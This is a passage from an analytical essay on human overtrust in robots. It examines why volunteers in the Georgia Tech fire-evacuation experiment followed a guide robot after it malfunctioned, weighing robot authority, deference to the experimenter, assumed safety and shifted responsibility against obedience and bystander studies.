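The Georgia Tech team had been trying to give its robots this kind of authority for years. In 2013, Robinette, Wagner and Howard, in *Building and Maintaining Trust Between Humans and Guidance Robots in an Emergency*, described guidance robots that they wanted evacuees to see as authority figures. They based the idea on a 1974 study by Bickman, who found that people were more likely to do what they were asked by someone in an official uniform than by someone in a commercial uniform or ordinary clothes.

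One evacuation robot had red and white stripes, exit signs and a fire department seal. Another was a white cylinder with red arrows and the words "Emergency Evacuation Robot" along its back. Some people who saw the robots in a simulation thought the striped one did not look like a serious emergency responder, and some thought the white one was easy to lose in the smoke. The researchers then made both robots red, partly so that people would take them for certified responders, and gave them arms that could gesture as responders do when directing people.

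The corridor robot had several of these features, including the bright colour, the label and the arms. According to Georgia Tech Research Institute, the researchers suggested after the experiment that the robot may have become an "authority figure". They had designed their robots to have roughly that effect. But Wagner and colleagues did not list authority among the possible explanations they published two years later.

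The 2013 paper does not distinguish authority based on position from authority based on knowledge. Robinette and colleagues wrote that evacuees assume firefighters, police officers and uniformed shop staff are good sources of knowledge, regardless of their personal experience with them. If uniforms work for that reason, a visible failure should weaken their effect, because a uniform is poor evidence that someone knows the building once he has shown that he doesn't. The corridor explanation works only if there is a kind of authority that does not depend on seeming knowledgeable.

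### What the corridor experiment could test

Nobody tested whether the robot's official appearance mattered. None of the conditions that Wagner lists in his slides used a robot without the label.

The exploratory conditions provide a little indirect evidence. If people followed the robot because of its position, telling them it had broken down should have discouraged them, since that is close to taking it off duty. They still accepted its guidance. But by the time they opened the door, the robot was running again, with its lights on and its arms pointing, and they may have assumed that someone had repaired it and put it back to work.

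An official label evidently did not guarantee compliance either, since five of the 16 people in the exploratory conditions did not go where the robot directed them. We would expect this if a robot's authority has limits, as a steward's does. People who would normally follow a steward's directions may still refuse to walk into a cupboard used to store furniture.

The remaining evidence is what the volunteers said about the sign. Booth and colleagues, who report these remarks, were not part of the corridor team and give no count beyond "several". The volunteers were also explaining a choice they had already made. Even if the sign did influence them, it may not have been because it gave the robot an official position.

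A sign reading "Emergency Guide Robot" also implies that somebody built the robot for emergencies and gave it the information it needs, which would give it authority based on knowledge. The sign could also have made the detour easier to excuse. A reader commenting on a blog post about the experiment pointed out that taking people to a meeting room was plainly not the main purpose of a robot with that label. A sign that lights up in a smoky corridor also attracts attention whatever is written on it. Removing the sign would remove all of these influences, so a fall in compliance would not by itself show that people had been obeying the robot because of its role.

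According to the Georgia Tech Research Institute, Robinette asked whether people would leave their babies with a robot if it carried a sign saying it was a child-care robot. In Booth and colleagues' experiment at a university dormitory, only three of 16 people who were alone let in an unmarked robot, while 16 of 21 let in one that appeared to work for a food delivery company. But a delivery robot has a reason to come in, which is different from having the authority to tell people what to do.

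### Robots that give orders

The evidence is better on whether people obey robots in official roles. Much of it comes from experiments modelled on Stanley Milgram's 1960s studies, in which an experimenter told people to keep giving a stranger what they believed were electric shocks. Researchers now use milder tasks for ethical reasons.

In *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?* (2013), Cormier, Newman and colleagues used a boring task to test obedience. Participants had to change the extensions of hundreds of image files from "jpg" to "png". The experimenter who told them to keep going was either a 27-year-old man or a Nao, a humanoid robot 58 centimetres tall. Both were called Jim, according to the magazine Discover.

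According to IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss*, 86% of participants obeyed the man in a lab coat, while 46% obeyed the robot. An earlier report, *Placing robots in positions of authority* (2013), limits its finding to "our particular robot", which people obeyed less than a human. That robot was small and had a gentle voice, so it was not an obvious authority figure, and people might have obeyed a larger one more often.

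Many of those who obeyed the robot did so reluctantly, after arguing with it or trying to avoid the task. They evidently did not need to be convinced that the work was worthwhile, which supports the idea that a role can produce obedience without agreement. But Cormier and colleagues noticed that some people seemed to transfer the robot's authority to a person, so they may have been obeying whoever was running the experiment. The researchers also noticed that people may assume a robot is malfunctioning when it asks for something unusual. That suspicion would give people a reason to stop only if the robot's authority depended at least partly on its competence.

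A larger robot may not have been obeyed more. *Please continue, we need more data* (Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues, 2016) reports a series of similar experiments with a human, a remote-controlled robot and robots with different bodies. About half of the participants kept working for a robot after saying they wanted to stop. The paper found no effect of the robot's body or of how autonomous it seemed, and suggests that obedience may be more closely related to how much authority people think the robot has. That link is a correlation, and people who have just obeyed a robot for an hour may be inclined to describe it as an authority.

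At first sight, these rates are too low to explain why all 26 people in the main study followed the robot. If each had had a 46% chance of obeying, the chance of all 26 doing so would have been less than one in 100 million. Even at the 86% rate that the man in the lab coat achieved, it would have been about one in 50.

But the orders were very different. Participants in the file-renaming task wanted to stop, and the robot told them to continue. The corridor volunteers presumably wanted to leave the building, and the robot only told them which way to go. A robot needs much less authority to direct people to one of two exits than to keep them at a task they want to quit, so we should expect more compliance in the corridor, although the experiments don't show how much more.

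Robots can persuade people to do not only dull tasks but also things that seem wrong. *Overtrusting robots*, by Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues, describes an experiment in which a very human-like robot acting as an authority got participants to obey morally controversial requests that broke rules set beforehand. An evacuee who ignores an exit sign also breaks a rule of sorts, but the robot has told her that it is for her own safety.

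### When authority makes a robot less persuasive

The experiments so far compare a robot in charge with a human in charge. Researchers have to give the same robot different roles to find out whether being in charge matters.

Saunderson and Nejat, at the University of Toronto, varied the authority of the humanoid robot Pepper in a study of 32 people. For half of the participants, Pepper was the experimenter, and no human researcher was in the room. For the rest, a person was in charge and Pepper was only an assistant. People were more willing to trust the assistant for help, according to Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?*. This is the opposite of what the position explanation predicts.

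Saunderson suggested that people may find it hard to see a robot as a legitimate authority. The University of Toronto's *humanoid robots that behave with less authority are more persuasive* also raises the possibility that people feel threatened by a robot that acts as if it is in charge. The aversion seemed particularly strong among men, but with only about 16 people in each role, that difference is tentative at best.

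*Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025) describes earlier results on robot authority as mixed, but one team it cites found that people were more likely to comply with a robot they perceived as having more authority than the experimenter. In another experiment, each participant worked with both a human and a robot, and whichever had authority influenced the participant significantly more. This experiment most clearly supports the idea that a role can produce compliance, since the role had an effect whether a person or a machine held it.

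These results are easier to reconcile if people accept a robot's authority only over certain things. A steward, for example, can tell the audience which door to use, but not to hand over their phones. According to the same 2025 review, Jois and Wagner found that people were less likely to comply with punishments given by a robot and may not accept a robot's authority to punish. Goetz and colleagues found that people complied more when a robot's tone matched the seriousness of the task. The corridor robot was labelled as an emergency guide and gave directions during an emergency, so its role suited its instructions unusually well. Pepper's authority to run a psychology experiment was less obvious.

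A robot does not seem to need to look human for people to follow it. Several teams varied how human-like a robot was and found no significant effect on compliance, and the corridor robot had few human features besides its arms. However, Agrawal and Williams's *Would You Obey an Aggressive Robot* tested a robot security guard outside the laboratory, and the 2025 review reports that people complied with it more often when they thought it was more human-like.

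The Toronto experiment also offers another way to understand the corridor robot. An experimenter had asked the volunteers to follow it, so some may have seen it as an assistant to the person in charge rather than as an authority itself.

### Whether a robot's standing survives a failure

The corridor explanation depends on the robot's authority surviving a malfunction. The experiments by Cormier, Geiskkovitch, Saunderson and their colleagues did not test this, because the robot did not fail before giving its instructions. They show only how far people obey a working robot.

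In Salem and colleagues' experiment in the Hertfordshire house, participants largely kept complying with the robot after it had failed. It was a home companion with no official role, so people can keep complying with a robot after a failure even if its position gives it no authority, at least when little is at stake.

The emergency maze is a closer test because its robot had signs identifying it as an emergency robot. Its role didn't change when it failed, yet only about half of the participants used it again. If the signs gave the robot any authority, the failure seems to have removed much of it, or the authority was too weak to outweigh people's doubts about the robot's competence.

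In Nayyar and colleagues' simulation, everyone had seen the robot take a detour. People followed it slightly more often when it called itself an emergency robot than when it said only that it was a robot, but the 7-point difference could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.5). The true effect of mentioning the role could be anything from a fall of about 9 points to a rise of about 23. About two-thirds of people did not follow the robot even when it mentioned its emergency role.

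A robot's authority may be weaker on a screen. Bickman found that people tended to say they would refuse a request from someone in uniform, but complied when they were actually asked. A person at home on a computer is in a nearly hypothetical situation, and may easily dismiss a robot that she would obey in person.

This cannot be the full explanation, since people also follow official-looking robots on screen as long as the robots have done nothing wrong. When Robinette and Howard took 15 volunteers through seven simulated evacuations, with and without robots, all of them followed the robot in the first scenario that had one. The robots were the early striped and white designs. In the emergency maze, too, nearly everyone went back to a robot that had guided them well. The explanation must also cover why a robot would keep its authority after failing in person but not on a screen. Bickman's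 result does not explain this, because the people in uniform had not done anything incompetent.

A robot may also have less standing to lose than a firefighter. People recognise a fire service uniform because they know about the fire service, but hardly anyone has met an official evacuation robot. *Beyond Collision Avoidance*, the 2026 study of robots making way for evacuees, says that legal liability and problems with trust largely keep robots out of authoritative guiding roles, and it prefers robots that stay out of people's way. The corridor volunteers therefore had no earlier experience for judging how much authority such a robot should have. They had to go by its label and the fact that somebody had apparently allowed it to operate in the building.

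In *People Trust Robots, Even When They Don't Inspire Trust*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2016) asked where the robot would rank among other authority figures, such as a man in a hazmat suit, a woman in a business suit or an obviously panicky student. Each of them could lead volunteers to the wrong room first and then point to the same exit. If people still followed the man in the hazmat suit but not the woman in the business suit, a uniform would evidently protect its wearer from the effects of a mistake. People might still assume that a man in a hazmat suit knows more about the smoke, so a uniform with no connection to fires, such as a car park attendant's, would better test the effect of official position alone.

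The simplest version with robots would repeat the corridor experiment using a labelled robot and an unmarked one with the same lights and arms, and have each malfunction for half of its volunteers. If the position explanation is right, the malfunction should matter much less for the labelled robot. Suppose it reduced compliance from 95% to 93% with the label and from 80% to 50% without it. The researchers would then need a little over 50 people in each of the four groups, or about 210 in total, for an 80% chance of detecting this difference in the malfunction's effect. That is eight times as many people as in the main study.

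Researchers would also have to keep the experimenter's authority from transferring to the robot. The procedure in *A Matter of Height* (2025) might do this. Participants did a task on a computer, and the researchers then told them that the experiment was over. While they waited for their credits, a robot came in with a tablet and invited them to volunteer for a questionnaire of 300 questions. The researchers counted how many questions people agreed to answer for a short robot and a tall one. The same procedure could compare a robot with an official label to one without, after both had gone to the wrong room.

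## Deference to the experimenter and the missing sense of danger

At the start of the session, an experimenter had asked the corridor volunteers to follow the robot, and some may have thought the request still applied when they opened the door and saw the robot pointing. They also knew they were taking part in a university study, so they may have doubted that the smoke could hurt them.

People who know they are in an experiment tend to look for signs of what the researchers want. Orne (1962), in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, called these signs demand characteristics. They include campus rumours about the study, the way researchers recruit people, the laboratory itself, and anything the experimenter says or implies. The procedure can also reveal the study's purpose. Orne wrote that if researchers give the same test twice with some treatment in between, even the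 dullest student realises that the researchers expect a change.

### What people will do for an experiment

To find out whether hypnotised people are unusually obedient, Orne needed a task that people who were not hypnotised would refuse or soon abandon, and he had trouble finding one. In one attempt, each participant received about 2,000 sheets of random digits and was told to add each adjacent pair. Each sheet required 224 additions, or about 448,000 for the whole stack. The experimenter took away the participant's watch and said he would return eventually. After five and a half hours, the participant was still working and the experimenter gave up.

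The next version was deliberately pointless. After each sheet, participants picked up a card telling them to tear the sheet into at least 32 pieces and start on another. They still kept going for several hours, with little sign of hostility. When the experimenters asked afterwards, participants said they had taken the task for an endurance test or something similar.

Orne also describes two groups of people who were asked to do five push-ups. Acquaintances who had agreed to do an experimenter a favour tended to ask "Why?", while people who had agreed to take part in a brief experiment tended to ask "Where?"

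These were informal trials with three or four people in each group, and none of the tasks was dangerous. Still, people who will do arithmetic for hours because it is part of an experiment might well follow a robot to the back of a building for the same reason.

### Obeying, helping and feeling safe

The corridor volunteers may have followed the robot partly because they were in an experiment. They may have been obeying the experimenter, who had told them to follow it. They may have wanted to give the researchers a useful result. Or they may have assumed that a university would not let them come to harm.

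The experimenter had told participants to follow the robot to the meeting room. That instruction did not cover leaving the room, but nobody had withdrawn it. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, the researchers suggested that people may have thought they had to follow the robot to complete the experiment.

The two people who waited beside the robot for further instructions fit this explanation well, because they behaved more like participants expecting to be told what to do next than like people escaping a fire. The broken-robot condition fits it less well, because people still followed the robot later even though announcing the breakdown had more or less cancelled the instruction to do so. However, they could have taken the robot's return to mean that the experimenters wanted them to follow it again.

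Wanting to be a good participant differs from obedience because it depends on what the person thinks the study is for. Orne noticed that people often asked afterwards whether they had ruined the experiment. He thought they tried to work out its purpose and then behave in a way that supported the hypothesis, largely without realizing it.

But the Georgia Tech team had expected the malfunction to make people less willing to follow the robot. A helpful volunteer who guessed this would have walked away from the robot towards the marked exit. The wish to help can explain the result only if the volunteers guessed wrong. They had some reason to, because the researchers had said they were testing the robot's ability to guide people to a room, and a volunteer who wanted the study to succeed might have tried to help the robot do well.

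Researchers could test this by telling half of the volunteers that the study is about how well people remember a route. Those volunteers could best help by finding their own way out. Obedience to the experimenter should not depend on the stated purpose in this way, as long as both groups are still told to follow the robot.

A volunteer who assumes the experiment is safe may follow the robot without any wish to obey or help the experimenter, because she doesn't think her choice of exit could hurt her.

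### When following a bad guide is reasonable

Someone who thought the fire was staged may have judged the risk correctly. Suppose that following a bad guide in a real fire would do her 100 units of harm, and that after watching the robot drive in circles she thinks there is a 50% chance it is wrong. If she is sure the fire is real, her expected harm from following the robot is 100 × 0.5, or 50 units. If she thinks there is only a 5% chance that the fire is real, her expected harm falls to 100 × 0.05 × 0.5, or 2.5 units.

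Her estimate of p is the same in both cases, so she has neither forgotten nor excused the malfunction, but the loss, L, is now so small that p hardly matters. She is not overtrusting the robot either, because she has not underestimated L. If she was relying on anyone to keep her safe, it was Georgia Tech, which used non-toxic smoke and thanked its own Fire Safety Office for supporting the research.

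A missing sense of danger explains why the malfunction might have made no difference, but not why people followed the robot. A participant who believed the fire could not hurt her would have thought the marked exit was safe too. If all 26 people in the main study had chosen between the two by tossing a coin, the chance of all of them following the robot would have been about one in 67 million.

But when little is at stake, a small reason is enough to settle a choice. She might have followed the robot out of curiosity or politeness, or because she wanted to finish the session. The researchers' guesses, according to the Christian Science Monitor, included both politeness and the absence of real danger. The assumption of safety therefore explains the behavior best when combined with another explanation. Someone who would never risk her life to obey an experimenter might readily obey one in a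 fire she thinks is fake.

### What the Hertfordshire participants said

The best evidence about what people were thinking comes from the home-robot study at the University of Hertfordshire, where people largely complied with odd requests whether or not the robot had made mistakes. In *Towards Safe and Trustworthy Social Robots*, Salem, Lakatos and colleagues analysed how the 40 participants explained their actions in open-ended questionnaire answers, for instance about the decision to throw the letters in the bin. The researchers grouped the answers into three categories, and one person's answers could fall into more than one.

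| Category | What people said | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| "Autopilot mode" | They took orders or followed instructions without questioning them | 26 (65%) |
| Experimental circumstances | They cited the experiment, or said they would not normally act this way | 8 (20%) |
| Regret | They felt bad about what they had done | 6 (15%) |

A second person independently categorised a quarter of the answers and largely agreed with the first. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, ranged from 0.75 to 1 (perfect agreement).

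The largest category is also the hardest to interpret. One person in it "thought it was odd but did not question the decision, followed instructions". Her answer shows that she complied without deliberating much, but not whether she was obeying the robot or the researchers who had left her alone with it.

The categories also overlap in meaning. One participant counted under experimental circumstances knew it was an experiment and "thought it best to do as I was told", which also describes following instructions. The 20% includes people who said only that they would not normally act this way and may not have mentioned the experiment. Yet Salem and colleagues describe the whole 20% as people who explicitly said they had complied because it was an experiment.

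Salem and colleagues point out that this figure could still be too low, because nobody asked participants directly whether being in an experiment had influenced them. A participant asked why she threw away somebody's letters may think it too obvious to mention that she was in a study. But a direct question would have given participants a respectable excuse for something they may have regretted.

Some participants reportedly saw the robot as a remote-controlled extension of the researcher or programmer, so to them obeying it was little different from obeying the experimenter. Flook and colleagues raise a similar doubt about trust questionnaires, since someone who says she trusts a robot may be rating the researcher who programmed it. Seeing the robot this way could also explain why its mistakes mattered so little. A participant who thinks a request comes from a researcher has no reason to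 ignore it just because the robot went the wrong way earlier.

A few participants mentioned Milgram's obedience experiments. Salem and colleagues take this as a hint that these participants associated the robot with some form of authority. It could also mean that they suspected the researchers were testing their obedience, which is the kind of guess Orne had in mind. We can't tell from the remarks alone whether such a suspicion made anyone more or less compliant.

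In interviews, some people said they were so absorbed by the novelty of the experience that they would have done anything the robot asked. That is a different reason from deference, and it might wear off after a month of living with a robot. Salem and colleagues say it is unclear whether the "autopilot mode" would persist over a long period or outside an experiment.

### What the corridor volunteers said about the fire

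Several corridor volunteers thought the danger was part of the experiment, and others did not feel they were in immediate danger despite the smoke. But Wagner and colleagues observe that people followed the robot's directions whether or not they said the experiment had seemed realistic.

That observation counts against the idea that people ignored the malfunction because they thought the fire was fake. If that were the reason, participants who found the fire convincing should have been more reluctant to follow a robot that had just got lost, but none of them refused in the main study.

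This evidence is weaker than it appears, however. Wagner and colleagues do not say how many people found the emergency realistic, and only those who had also seen the malfunction matter here. If three of the 13 people on the circuitous route thought the fire was real, and each had a 50% chance of refusing to follow the robot, there would still be a one in eight chance that all three followed it.

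A volunteer could also have found the smoke and the alarm realistic without feeling in danger, because she was sure the researchers had arranged them. To test properly whether volunteers assumed they were safe, the researchers would need to know how likely each volunteer thought she was to get hurt when she was standing in the doorway.

A volunteer who suspected that a fire was staged might still say afterwards that it had seemed real. Orne warned of a "pact of ignorance" between participants and experimenters. Participants know that seeing through a deception can spoil their data, and experimenters do not want to lose the data, so neither has much reason to bring up any suspicions. Researchers would then count as convinced some people who had felt safe all along.

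The observation is consistent with deference to the experimenter, because everyone had received the same instruction to follow the robot, whatever they later thought of the smoke. Someone who believed the fire was real might have felt less bound by an instruction about getting to a meeting room, but nobody had told her to stop following the robot, and it was still giving directions.

Orne suggested comparing participants' behaviour with what they thought the experimenter expected. In one of his studies, an effect appeared only among people who could state the hypothesis. The corridor researchers could not have made the same comparison in their main study because all the participants behaved the same way.

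### Online participants who left the robot

People in the online simulations were also taking part in an experiment, yet many abandoned a robot that had failed. About half did so in the emergency maze, and in the simulated office only 24% followed the robot after its detour. This is the main objection to the idea that people followed the robot in the corridor because they were in an experiment.

The objection especially weakens the explanation that people followed the robot because they assumed they were safe. The online participants were at their own computers, in no danger. If a lack of danger were enough to make people follow a bad guide, the online participants should have followed it at least as readily as the people who could smell smoke.

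It is weaker evidence against the idea that people were deferring to the experimenter, because the online participants had less reason to defer. They had no researcher nearby, and the instructions had told them clearly that they could choose, so leaving the robot could hardly look like disobedience.

The mazes may even have encouraged people to stop following the robot. *The Effect of Robot Performance on Human-Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Wagner and Howard, 2015) describes a survey after the first maze that asked participants whether they had trusted the robot, just before they had to choose again. This closely resembles Orne's example of giving a test twice. A participant whose robot had just failed could easily guess that the researchers wanted to know whether she would change her mind.

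Nearly all the people with a good robot in the emergency maze chose it again when asked a second time, so asking twice did not unsettle everyone. But those people had no reason to think the researchers expected them to switch. Asking twice could have exaggerated the effect of a failure in the maze, and the instruction to follow the robot could have concealed that effect in the corridor.

Nobody has tested this directly, though it would be fairly cheap. Researchers could run the simulated office in a laboratory, with an experimenter in the room who introduces the robot and asks people to follow it to the meeting. The instructions for half of the participants would omit the statement that any path is acceptable. If compliance after the detour rose from 24% to 70% or 80%, deference would explain much of the gap between the simulation and the real building. If it stayed near 24%, something else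 would have to explain the gap.

Orne's work on hypnosis suggests another method. He asked some people to pretend to be hypnotised, and Simply Psychology's *Demand Characteristics In Psychology* reports that they could fool even well-trained hypnotists. Researchers running the corridor experiment could tell a separate group that the fire was fake and ask them to act as they thought a genuine participant would. If they all followed the robot, the cues in the experiment would be enough to produce the result. This would not prove that the cues were the cause, because the genuine participants may have paid less attention to them.

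### Virtual reality

The procedure in *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* partly addresses deference to the experimenter, because participants learn beforehand that they do not have to follow the robot.

Each participant first meets a real robot in the laboratory, then puts on a headset and enters a virtual copy of the room and robot. The virtual robot gives her a tour of several university buildings, which she believes she is there to evaluate. In one building, it explains that she may leave by any exit and asks her to lead the way out. In the next, it makes two obvious navigation errors and wanders before finding the right room.

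An emergency then begins. In one version, a gunman enters the building and she hears shots and screams. In the other, smoke fills the corridors and other characters collapse. In both, the robot leads her away from clearly marked exits. The researchers can gauge her stress from her grip strength and pupil size, so they do not have to rely on her saying afterwards that she was frightened.

If people still followed the robot after practising leaving without it, they are very unlikely to have thought they had no choice. But they could still have been deferring to the experimenters, who had fitted their headsets and sent them on a tour with the robot as their guide. They might also have thought that permission to leave by any exit applied to the tour and not to an emergency.

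Stress would not show that participants believed they were in danger, either, since people can be frightened by a film without thinking it could hurt them. Someone in a headset knows the smoke is not real, probably with more certainty than anyone in the corridor did. But the researchers could at least compare people who showed strong signs of stress with those who stayed calm. If only the calm ones followed the robot after its errors, that would support the idea that people followed it because they assumed they were safe.

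The researchers expected that people would tend to follow the robot even when it was unreliable. They were still running the experiment when they described it in 2022, and the paper gives no results. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises*, also describe a virtual-reality system for such experiments, which they built partly because staging a real-world crisis would be prohibitively difficult.

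### People who do not know they are in a study

A more direct way to remove deference to the experimenter is to study people who do not know they are being studied. Salem and colleagues think this could be very informative, though they doubt an ethics board would approve it for robots in people's homes. Researchers have done it with small requests. In one study, a robot asked students to let it into their dormitory, and many did. So people sometimes comply with a robot even when they have no experimenter to please. But these students had not seen the robot malfunction, and they were not trying to escape a fire.

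Some evidence also comes from ordinary life. Salem and colleagues compare their participants to drivers who follow a satnav too closely, and they cite a newspaper's claim that 300,000 car accidents in Britain were connected with such devices. The number may not be reliable, and some of the drivers could have crashed because they were looking at the screen. Still, drivers who follow bad directions are not doing it to help a researcher. The comparison lacks a visible failure beforehand, though, since many drivers never discover that their satnav has taken them on a poor route.

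Wagner argues that evacuation research must include real robots operating as they would in a real emergency. He accepts that simulations are useful but wants researchers to check them against real-world experiments, because a mistaken assumption about how people behave could eventually put evacuees at greater risk.

### The limits on staging danger

Researchers cannot settle the matter by exposing participants to a real fire, because ethics boards (called institutional review boards in the United States) have to approve experiments on people and would not allow one that put them in serious danger. Wagner and colleagues say this is why most experiments on trust limit the risk to losing money.

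People who believe a fake emergency is real may panic and get hurt. The corridor experiment therefore had to be convincing enough for researchers to learn something about behavior in real fires, but not so convincing that someone ran through the smoke and fell.

According to Salem and colleagues, it would be unethical for researchers to make a robot seem more dangerous by falsely telling people that it is faulty or unsafe and that the researchers can barely control it, because the stress would be unwarranted. They add that even if an experiment involved a realistic risk, people might feel safe simply because they knew that a university had approved it.

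An unannounced fire drill would avoid some of these problems. A robot could spend several weeks showing visitors around an office building and occasionally take a wrong turn. When the alarm sounded, it would point towards a safe but unfamiliar exit. The people in the building would not have volunteered for an experiment that day, and no experimenter would have told them to follow the robot. An ethics board would still have to decide whether researchers could record people without asking first and tell them only afterwards.

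Some of them would guess that it was a drill and feel safe. That would be less of a flaw than in a laboratory, because people often assume that a real alarm is false. An office worker who follows a bad guide because she doubts there is a fire makes the same judgement as a corridor volunteer who thought the smoke was part of the study, but in her case the fire could be real.

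## Shared and displaced responsibility

A volunteer who believed the fire was real but doubted the robot might still have followed it because she no longer felt solely responsible for finding the way out. This could have happened through diffusion of responsibility, where people feel less responsible because others present could also act, or through displacement of responsibility, where they feel less responsible because the blame seems to fall on whoever directed them.

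Responsibility is diffused when a man smells gas in a shared house and does nothing because his four housemates can smell it too. It is displaced when he turns a valve because the landlord told him to over the phone, and he thinks any damage will be the landlord's fault. Diffusion should increase with the number of people who could act and does not require an order, whereas displacement requires only one other party, who must be giving directions.

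### Students who overheard a seizure

To test for diffusion of responsibility, Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, put each student alone in a room to discuss college life over an intercom. The other voices were recordings, including one of a speaker who appeared to have a seizure. The student could not find out what the other supposed listeners were doing.

Of the 13 students who thought they alone could hear the seizure, 85% left their room to report it before the victim's voice cut out. That fell to 62% of the 26 who thought one other person was listening, and 31% of the 13 who thought four others were. If five people each had an independent 31% chance of responding, the victim would still have about an 84% chance of getting help (1 − 0.69^5). An evacuee who leaves her own escape to a faulty robot doesn't have other people who might act in her place.

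Darley and Latané suggested that bystanders share both the responsibility for helping and the blame for not helping. They also pointed out that a bystander may assume somebody else is already dealing with the emergency. This is a belief about the facts, and a bystander can hold it without feeling less responsible.

The students who knew about other listeners said this hadn't affected what they did. If people are unaware of diffusion of responsibility, we can't rule it out in the corridor just because no volunteer mentioned it.

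### Whether a robot can share responsibility

The corridor volunteers met the robot one at a time, so they had no companions to share responsibility with. Diffusion of responsibility could affect them only if they saw the robot itself as someone who could act.

Some evidence suggests that a robot can count in this way. In *Attribution of intentional agency towards robots reduces one's own sense of agency*, Ciardo, Beyer and colleagues (2020) had 30 people play a game with a small robot called Cozmo. A balloon inflated on a screen, and the player had to tap a cube to stop it before it burst. Players lost fewer points the later they stopped it, but lost the most if it burst. In some rounds Cozmo was asleep, and in others it could stop the balloon itself, in which case the player lost no points.

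When players stopped the balloon themselves, they rated their control over the result lower if Cozmo could also have acted. An air pump with the same influence on the game did not reduce their sense of control, while a robot and a human reduced it by similar amounts. Ciardo and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on seeing the other party as an agent with intentions.

The players do not seem to have been making excuses. In *Losing Control in Social Situations*, which used a similar game, people felt less in control when a co-player was present, however many points they had lost. If they had been trying to shift the blame, their sense of control should have dropped most after heavy losses.

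*Modulations of one's sense of agency during human–machine interactions* found that people's sense of agency was much lower when they worked with a servomotor than with a humanoid robot. If people share responsibility only with things that seem to have intentions, a bare motor should have reduced it less. The experiment inferred agency from people's estimates of short time intervals instead of asking how much control they felt, which may explain the conflict.

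Diffusion of responsibility would explain why two people waited beside the corridor robot more naturally than why 26 went where it pointed. A volunteer who felt that the robot shared the job of finding an exit might have looked less carefully for one herself. But bystander experiments study people's failure to help someone else, whereas the volunteers did act, and they acted to help themselves.

Watching the robot get lost should also have made volunteers less willing to leave the search to it, unless diffusion of responsibility doesn't depend on the other party's competence. The evidence that it doesn't is very weak. Darley and Latané told only five students that the other listener was a premedical student who sometimes worked in an emergency ward. All five reported the seizure, and the information made no detectable difference to how readily they did so. If competence is irrelevant for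 robots too, a robot that drives in circles might diffuse responsibility as well as one that doesn't.

Diffusion of responsibility among people may matter more in real evacuations, where people are often in groups. Nayyar and Wagner note that crowds tend to head for the same exit and create deadly choke points. A robot might have to persuade someone to leave a crowd in which everyone assumes someone else has checked the route.

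### Who bears the loss

Displacement is closer to how Stanley Milgram explained his obedience experiments. He thought an obedient person comes to see himself as an agent carrying out someone else's wishes, and so no longer feels responsible for his actions. *The effect of military training on the sense of agency* recounts that 65% of Milgram's participants gave shocks they were told were dangerous. *The obedient mind and the volitional brain* objects that his studies described when coercion works but did not address how.

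*Only giving orders?* (Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard, 2018) tested whether following orders changes how people experience their own actions. Volunteers took turns as a commander, an agent who delivered painful shocks, and a victim. The researchers measured intentional binding, the tendency to perceive a voluntary action and its effect as closer together in time. By this measure, agents had a weaker sense of agency when the commander forced them to act than when they chose freely.

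Instructions from a robot seem to have a similar effect. In *When robots tell you what to do* (Barlas, 2019), people pressed keys either freely or on instruction from a human or a humanoid robot. They felt less control over the instructed actions, by about the same amount for human and robot instructions. However, the key presses only produced tones and pictures, so there was little blame to shift.

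Volunteers in the corridor could not shift much blame to the robot either, because blaming it would not have undone any injuries they suffered by following it. Wagner and colleagues distinguish evacuees from people who operate robots because an evacuee has no control over the robot and has to choose between its instructions and her own intuition while she is in physical danger.

In the risk formula, R = L × p, displacement can remove only the part of L that consists of blame. Suppose a volunteer would suffer 100 units of loss from injuries and 10 from blame if she followed a bad guide, and she thinks there is a 50% chance the robot is wrong. Her risk is 110 × 0.5, or 55 units. Shifting all the blame to the robot lowers her risk only to 50. If the robot instead asks her to pour orange juice into someone else's plant, she risks no injury. If she again has a 50% chance of incurring 10 units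 of blame, displacement reduces her risk from 5 units to zero.

Displacing responsibility could still lead an undecided evacuee to follow the robot in a fire, if she would feel worse about an injury that resulted from her own choice than from the robot's advice. *Following wrong suggestions* (2019) compared people's reactions to imagined scenarios in which they followed a wrong suggestion from a computer or from a person. They felt less responsible when it came from the computer, but their regret, disappointment and guilt did not differ. So people may hand over responsibility to a machine without expecting to feel any better about the outcome. The study had no group that made the mistake without advice, so it can't show whether advice itself reduces regret.

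The malfunction should also have made the robot harder to blame, since someone who had just watched it drive in circles would find it less convincing to say that it misled her. If volunteers were following the robot to avoid blame, those who had seen it fail should have been less willing to follow it, but there was no sign of this in the main study.

### Harm to other people

People have more reason to displace responsibility when someone else would suffer. In the University of Hertfordshire's house, the letters and the plant belonged to somebody else, so participants who complied could blame the robot for the damage. But they were still wary of actions they could not undo, and some regretted what they had done, so they evidently still felt some responsibility.

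In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2021) concluded that delegating a morally sensitive decision to a machine relieved people of guilt more easily than delegating it to another person. This supports the idea that people displace responsibility onto machines in general, but these people were delegating to a machine, whereas the corridor volunteers were taking directions from one. In *Obedience to robot*, Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023) had a humanoid robot give the orders in a version of Milgram's experiment. Two people withdrew, the same number as with a human in charge, according to Science in Poland.

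A robot may need to seem capable of making its own decisions before people will blame it. *Who is responsible?* (2025) describes an experiment by Furlough and colleagues in which people blamed an autonomous robot for an error almost as much as they blamed a human. They blamed a non-autonomous robot only about as much as the surroundings. But the same paper cites another experiment in which people held partners more responsible when those partners seemed to have less agency. A volunteer also may not have had to blame the robot at all, since she could have blamed whoever programmed it or put it in the corridor.

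### A robot at the dormitory door

Booth and colleagues tested whether students would let a robot into a secured building, where a mistake could harm everyone who lived there. They placed a small wheeled robot outside two Harvard dormitories, with an operator hidden nearby. As people approached, it said, "Hello! Would you let me in?" It could follow them inside only if someone held the door or pressed the button that opened it.

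Signs at the entrances discouraged students from letting strangers in, and less than a week earlier the university had emailed them a warning about thieves who followed residents inside. In some trials, the robot was already inside and asked people to let it out. In others, it carried a box of cookies, displayed the name of a fictional company, Robot Grub, and said it was making a delivery.

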